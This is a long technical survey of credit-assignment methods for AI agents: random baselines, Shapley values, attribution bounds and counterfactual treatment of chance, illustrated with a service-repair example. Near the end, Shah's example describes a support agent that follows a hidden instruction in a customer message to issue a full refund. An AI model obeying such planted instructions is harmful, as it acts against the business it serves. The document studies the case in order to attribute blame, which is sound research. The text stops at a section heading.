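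An agent deciding what to do about a broken service needs a comparison with doing nothing from now on, since it can't undo the past. The service's owner, who wants to know whether having the agent was worthwhile, needs a comparison with doing nothing from the start, which is usually harder to make. An engineer who saved the machine's state just before the restart can run the alternative from there. Comparing with inaction from the start means reconstructing a longer series of events that never happened, including what other people would have done without the agent. If a technician would have replaced the server that afternoon, the 0.95 has to reflect that.

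### An action drawn at random

A random baseline asks whether it mattered that the agent chose its action with care. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, use it to find out which decisions of a trained agent are worth studying. They suspect that many trained policies are needlessly complex, and that an agent could act at random in many situations without losing much. They define the effect of action a in situation s as

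C(s, a) = V(policy, with a at this step) − average over random b of V(policy, with b at this step)

V is the expected total reward from the start of the run. A randomly drawn action replaces the one in question, and the agent's trained policy chooses every other action.

In the repair example, with a patch to follow, a random first step succeeds with probability

(0.70 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.575

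so the restart scores 0.60 − 0.575 = +0.025. It is slightly better than a blind choice, although worse than waiting. Restoring the backup scores +0.325, and it does so even for an agent that restores every time, since the random baseline takes no account of the agent's habits.

With this continuation, the score is high where a single mistake does lasting damage and low where the agent can correct it. For example, an agent at the edge of a lava pool might have four moves, three that still let it reach its goal and one that kills it. Each safe move scores 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, although it makes no difference which of the three the agent picks. On open floor, every move scores close to zero because the trained policy can correct a wrong move with little lost time.

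McNamee and Chockler tested the measure on 20 such tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. They ranked the agent's decisions by estimated effect, kept only the top-ranked ones and replaced the rest with random actions. If the ranking is good, the agent should still earn most of its original reward with only a small share of its own decisions.

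McNamee and Chockler compared their ranking with one based on fault localisation, a method from software debugging. To find a bug, a programmer runs many tests and suspects the lines of code that appear more often in failing runs than in passing ones. To rank an agent's decisions, the researcher makes the agent act at random in some situations and records how its success varies with which situations those are. The two rankings performed about equally well overall, as McNamee and Chockler acknowledge, but they argue that theirs is more direct and easier to interpret.

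The tie is not very surprising, because both methods measure what happens when random actions replace the agent's own. The main difference is that the causal measure changes one decision and leaves the rest to the trained policy, while the debugging method randomises several decisions in the same run. The final test is closer to the debugging method, since it also replaces many decisions at once. A decision that looks unimportant while the rest of the policy is intact may matter a great deal once other decisions are random. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work.

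Researchers still use random replacement. For example, Li and colleagues used it in the first of their two tests of Shapley credit in the key-and-door grid world.

### How many actions are there?

The random baseline gives equal weight to every available action, so it depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the agent's menu lists two ways of reinstalling the service, from a disk and over the network, each with a 0.10 probability of success. Or suppose it lists restoring twice because there are two identical copies of the backup. Either change alters the restart's score, even though the restart itself is unaffected.

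| Actions on the list at step 1 | Average outcome | Credit of the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, restart, restore, reinstall | 0.575 | +0.025 |
| The same, with a second way to reinstall (0.10) | 0.48 | +0.12 |
| The same, with a second copy of the backup (0.90) | 0.64 | −0.04 |

A single duplicate is enough to change the sign of the restart's credit. That credit approaches +0.50 as the list fills with ways of reinstalling and −0.30 as it fills with copies of the backup. The score against waiting stays at −0.10, because waiting is a fixed alternative that doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

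One possible repair is to group similar actions, draw a group at random and then draw an action from it. Extra copies of the backup would then not change the baseline. But someone has to choose the groups. If restarting and reinstalling form one group, with an average outcome of 0.35, and waiting and restoring each form their own, the random baseline becomes (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.65 and the restart scores −0.05.

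The same problem arises when the action is a number. Suppose an agent chooses how long to wait between attempts to reconnect, from 1 second to 100. If all delays are equally likely, about half the draws are longer than 50 seconds. The same choice can be expressed as a rate, from 0.01 to 1 attempts per second. If all rates are equally likely, about half the draws give a delay of less than 2 seconds. The options are the same in both cases, but the random baselines are very different.

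If an agent writes free text, its possible actions include every string of characters up to some length, and almost all of these are gibberish. Nearly any sensible message would earn credit against a uniform draw from them. An analyst can draw plausible alternatives from a language model instead, as Chen and colleagues do, but the model's probabilities then determine how much each alternative counts. If that model is the agent itself, the result is a self-baseline again.

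## How does the Shapley value share credit among the steps of a plan?

The deletion test had a problem with an agent that switches on a setting twice to be safe, because the order of testing determined which action counted as necessary. Leave-one-out credit doesn't depend on order. It is the outcome of the whole plan minus the outcome with one step replaced by its default action. But replacing either action with doing nothing still leaves the setting on at the end, so both actions score zero, although the plan would have failed without the pair.

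Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, describe the same problem with a lawn that is wet because it is raining and the sprinkler is on. Either one alone would make the grass wet, so changing one at a time reveals neither cause, and finding them requires changing both.

Leave-one-out scoring gives too much total credit when a plan needs both of its steps. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then unlock a door. Removing either step lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, so each step scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, although the plan gains only 1.

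To calculate the Shapley value, the analyst starts with every step at its default, puts the actual actions back one at a time, and records how much each one changes the outcome. Each action's credit is its average change across all possible orders. In the setting example, whichever action goes back first raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each action goes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. In the example of the key and the door, the step that goes back first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each again gets 1/2.

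The Shapley credit adds up to the actual gain in both cases, but each step gets 1/2 in both, so the scores don't show whether either step alone would have been enough or both were needed. Leave-one-out credit does distinguish the cases, giving each step 0 when either is enough and 1 when both are needed. The Shapley value divides up the total gain, and anyone who wants to know what would happen without a particular step still needs the leave-one-out figure.

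### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It was a contribution to game theory, for players who can form coalitions and have to divide what they earn together. To apply it to a plan of T steps, treat each step as a player. A coalition is a set of steps that keep their actual actions while all the other steps take their defaults. Its value, v(Z), is the expected outcome of the resulting plan. The Shapley value of step t is

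φ(t) = Σ [|Z|! × (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z with t) − v(Z)]

The sum runs over all coalitions Z that leave out t, and |Z| is the number of steps in Z. The last bracket is the amount t adds to the coalition. The fraction is the share of all T! orders in which exactly the steps in Z go back before t. Those steps can go back in |Z|! orders, and the steps after t in (T − |Z| − 1)! orders. In a plan of three steps, the fraction is 1/3 when Z is empty and t goes back first, 1/3 when Z contains both other steps and t goes back last, and 1/6 for each of the two coalitions that contain only one other step.

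"Order" here means the order in which the analyst puts the actions back, which may differ from the order in which the agent performs them. The restart always happens at step 1, even if the analyst puts it back after the patch.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, usually called axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores of all steps add up to the outcome of the whole plan minus the outcome with every step at its default. The word has nothing to do with computing cost. Leave-one-out credit fails this condition in both of the examples above.
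- **Symmetry:** two steps that would add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit. The two actions that switch on the setting are interchangeable in this sense.
- **Null player:** a step that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. This includes any step whose default is the action the agent actually took.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two separate outcomes, a step's credit is the sum of its credits for each. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, gives the example of spending on fruit and vegetables. The credit for total spending should equal the credit for fruit plus the credit for vegetables.

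Li and colleagues name only the first three axioms and describe the Shapley value as the unique rule that satisfies them, but it isn't unique without additivity. Splitting the total gain equally among all steps that add something to at least one coalition also satisfies those three. Suppose a task has two separately scored parts, one worth 8 points that depends only on the restart and one worth 2 points that depends only on the patch. Applying the equal split to each part separately gives the restart 8 points and the patch 2, but applying it to the total gives them 5 each. Additivity rules out this inconsistency, and the Shapley value gives 8 and 2 either way.

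### The repair plan in both orders

The agent in the repair example restarted the service and then patched it, which had a 0.60 chance of success. The default here is to wait at step 1 and do nothing at step 2, which has a 0.10 chance of success.

If the restart goes back first, the chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and the patch then raises it to 0.60. The restart adds 0.30 and the patch 0.20. If the patch goes back first, the chance rises from 0.10 to 0.70, and the restart then lowers it to 0.60. The patch now adds 0.60 and the restart −0.10. The averages are

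restart: (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = +0.10
patch: (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = +0.40

and they add up to the total gain of 0.50.

The restart's contribution of +0.30 is its advantage over a reference policy that waits and then does nothing. When the actions are restored in time order, the agent takes over from the defaults one step at a time, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma. The contribution of −0.10 is the restart's leave-one-out credit, because in the reverse order the rest of the plan is already in place when the restart is restored. In a two-step plan, the first step's Shapley value is therefore the average of its advantage and its leave-one-out credit.

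The restart's Shapley value is also an average over two continuations, one with the patch and one without, weighted equally. The agent did apply the patch, so half the weight goes to a continuation that didn't happen. The restart gets +0.10 as its share of the plan's success, but the relevant value for judging whether the agent should have restarted, given that it was going to patch anyway, is still −0.10.

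Averaging over orders determines how to treat the plan's other steps, but we still have to choose a default, as the following table shows.

| Default at steps 1 and 2 | Outcome with defaults only | Restart | Patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, nothing | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Restore, nothing | 0.80 | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Reinstall, nothing | 0.00 | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Random at both steps | 0.45 | +0.0375 | +0.1125 | +0.15 |

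When restoring is the default, the restart lowers the chance of success by 0.40 if it is put back first and by 0.30 if it is put back last, so it scores −0.35. In the bottom row, the four possible first steps are equally likely, and so are patching and doing nothing as the second step. The chance of success averages 0.45 over all eight plans and 0.50 over those that begin with the restart, so the restart adds 0.05 if it is put back first. With the patch already in place, the chance is 0.575 with a random first step and 0.60 with the restart, so the restart adds 0.025 if it is put back last.

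### When later actions respond to earlier ones

Li and colleagues adapt the Shapley value to agents that react to their surroundings. Their coalition game starts from the observed run rather than building the plan up, and each coalition is a set of actions to replace. The coalition's value is the observed outcome minus the expected outcome after the replacement. Both approaches give the same scores, because removing actions in one order is the reverse of adding them in the opposite order, and the Shapley value weights every order equally.

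The replacement actions come from a baseline policy, which can again be random, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own. If an agent always restarts and then patches, both steps are null players under a self-baseline and score zero. Li and colleagues nevertheless use the self-baseline for all their training runs.

In the calculations above, the patch stayed in place whatever happened at step 1, but in their game, an action outside the coalition stays in place only if the agent is in the same situation as in the observed run. If an earlier replacement has led to a different situation, the agent chooses again according to its policy. If the altered run later returns to the observed situation at the same step, the observed action applies again.

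To see what difference this makes, suppose the agent's policy is to patch after a restart but do nothing after waiting. If waiting replaces the restart, the agent no longer patches, and the chance of success is 0.10 instead of 0.70. The restart now adds 0.30 when doing nothing replaces the patch, and 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 when the agent decides for itself. The patch adds 0.20 after the restart and nothing after waiting. The Shapley values are

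restart: (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = +0.40
patch: (0.20 + 0) / 2 = +0.10

The scores were reversed when the patch was held fixed. Both calculations use the same defaults and observed plan, but the new rule also credits the restart for prompting the patch. The scores therefore depend on whether the continuation is a fixed sequence or a policy, even after averaging over orders.

### Four criteria and a locked door

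Among the four criteria Li and colleagues use to judge a credit score, "causal admissibility" requires zero credit for an action that could not have affected the outcome, and "causal power" requires non-zero credit for one that could. "Causal effect scaling" requires more credit for an action with a larger effect when the baseline policy is the same. In their test with a skill branch and a luck branch, their scores avoid errors that other measures make.

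The remaining criterion, "causal normality", is that when two actions have the same effects, more credit should go to the one whose worse alternatives were more likely under the baseline policy. For example, if a patch follows, the restart scores +0.50 against a policy that always reinstalls, but +0.25 against one that reinstalls half the time and restarts the other half.

The idea comes from psychology, through the earlier framework of Lee and colleagues. People explaining an event tend to pick out what was unusual. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but few people would blame the oxygen. If lightning strikes with probability 0.01, oxygen is present with probability 0.99, and the defaults follow these probabilities, the Shapley value of the lightning is about 0.985 and that of the oxygen is about 0.005. Two essential causes therefore get equal shares, as the key and the door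 did, only when their defaults are equally bad.

The key-and-door grid world from the discussion of outside reference policies shows both effects in a longer plan. The grid is five squares by five, and the agent has seven possible actions. Li and colleagues estimated each step's credit from 4,096 sampled coalitions and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

Li and colleagues say credit is nearly even under random replacements because every step has to be right. If success needs all n steps and the defaults always fail, restoring the last missing step produces the whole gain. Across all possible orders of restoring the steps, each step comes last equally often, so each gets 1/n, or about 0.08 in a plan of 13 steps. The scores gradually fall after the door because a randomly moving agent is more likely to reach the goal when it is already close.

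When the baseline was the walking policy that ignores walls, the steps after opening the door scored about zero because the policy would have taken the same actions. The steps it could not reproduce shared the credit evenly. Under both baselines, picking up the key (the third step) received about as much credit as opening the door (the eighth), even though the agent got no immediate reward for picking up the key.

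The experiment is an illustration and doesn't test which baseline is correct. The layout of the grid shows in advance which steps the walking policy can reproduce, and the scores are as expected.

### Contributions that cancel out

Li and colleagues state that their scores satisfy all four criteria, but their proof of causal power has a gap. They argue that if an action affects the outcome in some coalition, at least one term in the Shapley formula is non-zero, and that the sum can't be zero because every term has a positive weight. But the terms themselves can be positive or negative, so they may cancel out.

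Changing one number in the repair table produces a counterexample. Suppose a restart followed by a patch succeeded with probability 0.40 instead of 0.60. With waiting and doing nothing as the defaults, the restart would still add 0.30 if it were put back before the patch. If it were put back after the patch, it would lower the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.40, a contribution of −0.30. Its Shapley value would therefore be zero, the same as for an action with no effect.

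Lee and colleagues are more careful in the original framework, proving only weak explanatory power, which means that a cause receives non-zero credit "almost surely". Exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of possible cases because they require the contributions to cancel exactly. If a restart followed by a patch succeeded with probability 0.41, the restart would score +0.005.

This is little comfort in practice, because a score of +0.005 still makes the restart look unimportant, when it changes the chance of success by about 0.30 in one direction or the other. The argument also assumes that effects can vary continuously, but many tasks have only a few possible results, so a score of exactly zero doesn't require an unlikely coincidence of numbers. Suppose a lamp is off, each press of its switch turns it on or off, and the goal is to have light. An agent that presses the switch twice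 ends up in the dark. If the default is doing nothing, each press adds 1 when it is put back first and −1 when it is put back last, so both presses average exactly zero.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose reporting the variance of the contributions along with their average. The restart in the counterexample has an average of 0 but a variance of 0.09, while an action that never makes a difference has zero for both. Lee and colleagues prove that a cause can't have zero for both.

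### The cost of checking every combination

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the value of every coalition of steps, and a plan of T steps has 2^T coalitions. That is four for a plan of two steps, 8,192 for the route through the grid world, and more than a billion for a plan of 30 steps. If the outcome depends on chance, finding the value of even one coalition may take many runs.

An analyst can make the problem manageable by drawing some orders at random, instead of going through every order, and averaging each step's contributions over them. Each order requires the values of T + 1 coalitions, from the one with every step at its default to the full plan, and gives one contribution for each step.

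In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured how accurate this is. They study robots controlled by a neural network that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction into movements. Their players are blocks of input rather than actions, and each block is one kind of input during one phase of a task. They remove a block by replacing its input with something uninformative, such as an average image, and let the robot continue from wherever this leads. There are four kinds of input, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks and 1,048,576 coalitions. Sampling 128 orders requires only 128 × 21 = 2,688 evaluations.

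They checked the method on an artificial game small enough to calculate the exact Shapley values. The game had three versions, in which the blocks acted independently, depended on one another across time, or had explicit joint effects. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03 in all three, and the rank correlation with the true ranking stayed above 0.89.

An error of that size would hardly matter for the patch's score of +0.40, but it is almost as large as the restart's +0.0375 with random defaults. In a long plan, the average error can also be small even when many individual estimates are badly wrong. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of them essential, so each should get a credit of 0.01. In any sampled order, the step that is restored last gets all the credit. After 128 orders, about 28% of the steps will never have been last, so their estimated credit will be zero, even though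 the average error is well below 0.03.

Li and colleagues' estimator samples coalitions instead of orders and uses each one to update the scores of all steps. It samples very small and very large coalitions more often because they carry the most weight. It ran into a related difficulty in one experiment, where the agent had to make the right choice at every step of a chain. Performance fell as the chain grew longer because random replacements almost always broke the chain, so most of the comparison runs scored zero and the estimates became noisier.

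All these methods need an environment that an experimenter can reset and run again, not just records. Lee and colleagues argue that for yes-or-no variables, observing a system without intervening in it provides no information about their version of the Shapley value. Their argument extends the point from the example of the two tools that produced identical logs.

Leave-one-out credit takes much less computation than the Shapley value, since it needs only one evaluation of the full plan and one with each step removed. Kim and Park compared the two on 30 simulated robot tasks. They ranked the blocks by each method, then replaced up to five of the top-ranked blocks and measured how far the success rate fell. The Shapley ranking scored 0.810 and the leave-one-out ranking 0.780, which is not a clear difference. When they instead kept only the top-ranked blocks and replaced all the others, the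 Shapley ranking scored 0.104 and the leave-one-out ranking 0.017.

This pattern fits the definitions. Leave-one-out credit measures each block with all the others in place, so it is well suited to predicting what happens when a few are missing. It gives little information about which blocks would be enough on their own, whereas the Shapley value also counts what each block adds to small coalitions. Even so, 0.104 is a low score, and Kim and Park treat it only as evidence of how the rankings compare.

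Kim and Park also repeated the analysis with four kinds of replacement input: an average image, plain grey, a blurred image and random noise. The size of the scores depended on the replacement, but the rankings were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. They therefore trust the rankings more than the scores. In the repair example, however, the ranking also depends on the default. The patch ranks above the restart with three of the four defaults in the table, but below it when the default is to reinstall.

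### Does the average settle who gets credit for a joint effect?

Weitze raises a more basic objection. If two causes produce part of an effect together, each could reasonably be credited with that part, and the Shapley value's axioms do not determine how to divide the credit.

In the repair example, the restart on its own raises the chance of success by 0.30, and the patch on its own raises it by 0.60. Together, they raise it by only 0.50. The remaining −0.40 is a joint effect, or interaction, since it arises only when the agent does both:

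0.50 = 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.40

One could charge the −0.40 to the restart, because without it the patch would have had the whole interval to work. One could equally charge it to the patch, because without it the restart would have been purely helpful. Weitze accepts any division in which each cause receives its individual effect in full and some share, between none and all, of each joint effect. If λ is the restart's share of the interaction, the scores are

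restart: 0.30 − 0.40 × λ
patch: 0.60 − 0.40 × (1 − λ)

Restoring the actions in chronological order corresponds to λ = 0, and restoring them in reverse order corresponds to λ = 1. The Shapley value sets λ to one half, which Weitze considers only one possible summary. An analyst who finds one order more plausible might reasonably give it more weight.

Another kind of joint effect arises when the first action affects whether the second happens at all. If the agent patches only after a restart, one can credit the patch for its effect or the restart for prompting it. Weitze distinguishes two versions of the Shapley value for this case, which can give different scores. The first holds the other action fixed when a step is removed, and the second lets it respond. They correspond to the two earlier calculations, in which the restart scored +0.10 with the patch held fixed and +0.40 when the agent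 could decide again.

The best reply to this last point is that the two versions come from different games. Shapley's axioms apply once every coalition has a value, and the two versions assign different values to the coalition that includes the patch but not the restart. Its value is 0.70 if the patch is held fixed and 0.10 if the agent decides again. The axioms don't determine which number is right. The analyst settles that by choosing a baseline, and the axioms then give each step a single Shapley value.

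One reply to the claim that any value of λ is acceptable is that Weitze derives the permitted divisions from four properties that don't include Shapley's symmetry condition, which requires equal credit for two causes that contribute equally to every coalition. Together with the requirement that the scores add up to the combined effect, the four properties cover most of Shapley's conditions. Linearity includes additivity, and "No Credit for No Effect" corresponds to the null player axiom. "No Blame for No Harm" prevents negative credit for a cause that always helps. Despite its name, "Symmetry of Causal Changes" requires the rule to treat a first cause that brings about the second consistently with one that prevents it.

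Restoring that requirement determines λ. With the patch held fixed, the repair game is the sum of three simpler games. Only the restart matters in the first, where it adds 0.30, and only the patch matters in the second, where it adds 0.60. In the third, the two steps together add −0.40, and either alone adds nothing. The null player axiom and efficiency assign the full value of each of the first two games to the step that matters. In the third, the restart and the patch are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each −0.20. By additivity, the restart's credit is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 and the patch's is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40.

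The reply therefore shows that Shapley's axioms do determine the division, but it relies heavily on symmetry. Symmetry depends only on the values of the coalitions, and there may be reasons to distinguish between the steps of a plan that these values don't reflect. For example, the agent had already restarted the service when it decided to patch, so one might hold the later decision responsible for the interaction between the two. That would set λ at 0 and give the restart +0.30 and the patch +0.20, which are their advantages. Without such a reason, splitting the interaction equally is a sensible convention, but no measurement of the service could show that it is right.

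This matters more when joint effects are larger, and they can be substantial. For pairs of blocks from different phases, Kim and Park measured the difference between the effect of having both blocks and the sum of their separate effects. This difference, the interaction, was negative for about 31% of the pairs, as redundancy would predict. They then remeasured some of the strongest interactions with fresh samples. The interaction averaged +0.182 among 52 pairs that worked better together and −0.066 among 38 apparently redundant pairs. Its sign was less consistent for the redundant pairs, so redundancy seems to depend more on which other inputs are available.

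Weitze proposes reporting the lowest and highest scores a cause can receive under any permitted division, and calls these attribution bounds. The method covers two causes that occur one after the other. The bounds were wide in one of Weitze's applications, an experiment on how message framing affects people. They were narrow in another, a study of early-childhood programmes whose design ruled out most joint effects, so the choice of division made little difference there.

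In the repair example with the patch held fixed, the restart's bounds run from −0.10 to +0.30 and the patch's from +0.20 to +0.60. The patch therefore counts as helpful however the interaction is divided, while the restart does so only if its share of the interaction is less than three quarters.

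## Should chance events be held fixed in the comparison?

The restart's credit of −0.10 relative to waiting is a difference between two averages. Across many failed services, restarting and then patching brings back 60% in time, while waiting and then patching brings back 70%. Suppose one service has come back after a restart, and its owner asks whether the restart helped. The averages show that restarting was a poor choice, but not whether this service would have come back without it.

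An action that is bad on average can still help on a particular occasion. Pan and Schölkopf's split of a run into skill and luck measures only whether the action was good on average, since it gives the restart the same credit whether or not the service comes back. To judge whether the restart helped on this occasion, an analyst has to decide how chance events would have turned out if the agent had waited.

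### One random draw or two

A structural causal model makes this decision explicit by treating each quantity as a function of its causes and a hidden chance variable. Li and colleagues describe an agent's whole run this way, with each new situation depending on the previous one, the action and a random draw. Once all the draws are fixed, any change of action has a definite result.

In the repair example, let the hidden variable be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The service comes back if the number is below the plan's probability of success, which is 0.60 with the restart and 0.70 with waiting. Shared chance means using the same number for both plans.

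If the service came back after the restart, the number was below 0.60. Waiting would also have worked, since it works for any number below 0.70, so the restart's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. If the service stayed down, the number was between 0.60 and 1. Waiting would have worked with probability 0.25, because a quarter of that range is below 0.70, so the restart's credit is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

With independent chance, the analyst draws a new random number for the comparison case. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.70 whatever happened in the actual run, so the action's credit is +0.30 after a success and −0.70 after a failure.

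The luck that favours one action may also work against the other. Suppose the restart works if the number is below 0.60, but waiting works if it is above 0.30. The probabilities of success are still 0.60 and 0.70, but waiting would have failed in half of the runs where the restart worked and succeeded in every run where the restart failed.

| Chance in the two cases | Credit after a success | Credit after a failure | Average credit |
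|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Independent | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Opposed | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

The average is the same in every row when successful restarts are weighted by 60% and failed ones by 40%. With shared chance, for example, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.10. A trial that assigned thousands of failed services to one action or the other would find success rates of 60% and 70%, which are consistent with all three rows. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how often both actions would have worked on the same service, but nobody can observe both outcomes, which is Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

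Holding chance events fixed can change the sign of the credit. If chance events are drawn independently for the action and its alternative, the credit is the actual result minus the alternative's average result. It is therefore positive after every success and negative after every failure, unless the alternative is certain to succeed or fail. If a single random draw determines both results, an action that is worse on average never earns positive credit, even when it succeeds.

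This does not make the single draw correct. Suppose engineers later discover that half of the failures come from a stuck process and half from a damaged configuration file. Restarting fixes 0.90 of the stuck processes and waiting fixes 0.50. For damaged files, the rates are 0.30 with a restart and 0.90 with waiting. The overall averages are still 0.60 and 0.70, but three quarters of the successful restarts involve a stuck process, for which restarting was the better choice. Even with a shared draw within each kind of failure, the average credit for a successful restart is +0.33, not 0. Across all possible relations between the draws, the average lies between +0.33 and +0.50, which rules out both the shared and the independent figures in the table. Averages for narrower kinds of case can therefore reduce the uncertainty, but they rarely remove it.

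### Gumbel noise and methods that use hindsight

Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a general way to share chance in 2019. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, report the reason for their proposal. When situations fall into separate categories, several models can agree on every probability and still disagree about what would have happened in a given run. Oberst and Sontag chose one type of model, the Gumbel-max model, in which

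next situation = the s with the largest log P(s) + U(s)

The next situation is the s with the largest value of log P(s) + U(s). P(s) is the probability that s comes next, given the present situation and the action. U(s) is a random number drawn separately for each s from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. With this distribution, each s comes next with probability exactly P(s). To find out what another action would have led to, the analyst keeps the random numbers, substitutes the new probabilities and finds which s now has the largest value. Since nobody observes the random numbers, the analyst samples sets of them that are consistent with what happened.

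The Gumbel-max model has counterfactual stability, which means that a different result can replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplies the different result's probability by a larger factor than the observed result's. After a successful restart, switching to waiting multiplies the probability of success by 0.70/0.60 and the probability of failure by 0.30/0.40, so the result can't change to failure. With only two possible results, the model is equivalent to the single shared draw, and it gives the restart a credit of 0 after a success and −0.25 after a failure. With three or more possible results, stability narrows down the answers but doesn't always leave just one.

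Stability is a reasonable assumption if nothing is known about the mechanism, but it can mislead, as the two kinds of failure show. An analyst who applied it to the overall averages would conclude that no successful restart had made a difference.

Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the model to sequences of actions. Their algorithm takes an observed run and looks for the best alternative that changes at most a chosen number of actions. One application used data from cognitive behavioural therapy, where a therapist might ask which few decisions could have led to a better result for a particular patient.

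Thomas Mesnard and colleagues tried to account for luck without modelling what would have happened. In their 2021 method, counterfactual credit assignment, the baseline can depend on events after the action, provided those events carry no information about which action the agent took. If a network outage delayed the repair and would have happened anyway, the method can compare the run with others that had an outage, so that part of the luck cancels out.

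COCOA, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published in 2023, estimates whether the agent would still have obtained a reward under another action. It compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it is once the reward is known. Suppose an agent always patches, then restarts half the time and waits half the time. Restarts make up 0.60/1.30, or about 46%, of its successes, slightly below the 50% of the time it restarts, so they contribute slightly less than average. This describes restarts in general, but it doesn't establish whether any particular service would have recovered without one. Li and colleagues similarly note that "counterfactual" in this line of work refers to conditioning on later events, not to changing an action while keeping the hidden chance variables fixed.

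Quantile credit assignment, a method that Mesnard and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to holding chance events fixed. It treats a result's rank among results of the same action as a measure of luck. If a repair that began with a restart took longer than 80% of such repairs, the method compares it with the repair at the same rank for each alternative to restarting.

### Sharing chance until the two runs diverge

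Li and colleagues' own method reuses an observed random event in a compared run only if that run has the same situation and the same action at that step. Otherwise, it draws a new one. The restart and waiting are different actions, so a direct comparison of the two shares no chance events and gives the scores from independent draws, +0.30 and −0.70.

Li and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that every decision problem of the kind they study has a model with such independent draws and the same best policy. That is enough for finding a good policy, which depends only on averages, but it doesn't justify using the rule to explain a single run, because models with the same averages can lead to different explanations of that run.

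One of their examples doesn't follow their rule. An agent earns 1 point for choosing action 1 and nothing for action 0, plus 100 points if a coin lands heads. They give the effect of action 1 as exactly 1 point, with no variance, which requires the same coin toss in both cases. But their rule requires a second toss because the actions differ. Averaged over that second toss, the credit of action 1 against action 0 would be +51 if the first toss landed heads and −49 if it landed tails. The average credit is still 1 point, but it now varies with the first toss.

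Li and colleagues tested the method on a 100-step version of their task with a skill branch and a luck branch. Only the choice of branch and, on the skill branch, the last choice affect the result. They report results without noise and with random noise of standard deviation 3 added to the reward at every step. Over 100 steps, this noise has a combined standard deviation of about 30, while the best policy on the skill branch earns only about 0.5 more on average than the luck branch.

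The experiment compared the method with ten others, training each on 50 random seeds per noise level. A run counted as successful if, within 3,000 episodes, the agent went 200 episodes in a row choosing the best action with probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered.

Several rivals matched or beat the new method without noise, but with noise it had a higher success rate than all of them, and its successful runs learned fastest. Two standard training methods, PPO and REINFORCE, failed. In a simpler task, where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, the new method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and about 5% for PPO.

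We would expect this change in ranking if cancelling noise were the method's main advantage. But the new method also replays past runs selectively, and the test doesn't include a version that draws all chance events independently and keeps everything else the same. Sharing chance events also may not help equally at every step. If the compared run changes only an irrelevant choice in the middle, just one step has new noise. If it changes the first choice, the two runs follow different branches and most of the later noise is new. So under this rule, noise cancels least for the choice of branch, which is one of the two choices that matter.

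### When changing one step changes all the later ones

Drawing new chance events after a change causes a further problem when an analyst wants to find the step that decided the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah returns to each step in turn, has the agent make that choice again, and lets it continue from there many times. Each step's score is the resulting change in how often the run ends badly.

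Suppose the agent falls for the instruction 30% of the time, always when it makes the decision in the second step. Repeating the decision then avoids the refund in 70% of the new runs. Repeating the look-up also avoids it in 70% of runs, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Both steps get the same score, although the look-up had nothing to do with the refund.

Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which assigns blame to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, repeating the third or fourth step changes nothing, so the rule correctly selects the decision.

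However, the rule's result can change with more data. Suppose the agent had a 5% chance of backing out just before issuing the refund. With 20 replays, the interval for the refund step would usually include zero, and the blame would fall on the decision. With 2,000 replays, the interval would exclude zero and the blame would move to the refund step, even though the decision mattered far more.

Subtracting the scores of neighbouring steps avoids this. The chance of a good result is 0.70 before the look-up and 0.70 before the decision. After the decision it is 0 if the agent never backs out. The look-up therefore changed the chance by 0, and the decision changed it by −0.70. These changes are the two steps' advantages under a self-baseline, provided the tools always return the same results. A 5% chance of backing out would change these numbers only slightly.

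Shah tested the method only on artificial models with a known cause. In a three-step model, the rule correctly identified the middle step as the one that decided the outcome. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. A Shapley calculation assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to a third. The total was 0.909, very close to the correct 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work when the model fits their assumptions, but not how often the rule finds the right step in real agents.

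Shah notes that using the same random numbers in every run would help isolate a step's own effect. The agent would then normally make the same decision after the repeated look-up, so the look-up would get no blame. Shah leaves this for later work because it is difficult when a language model reads different text in different runs.

### Sharing chance after the runs diverge

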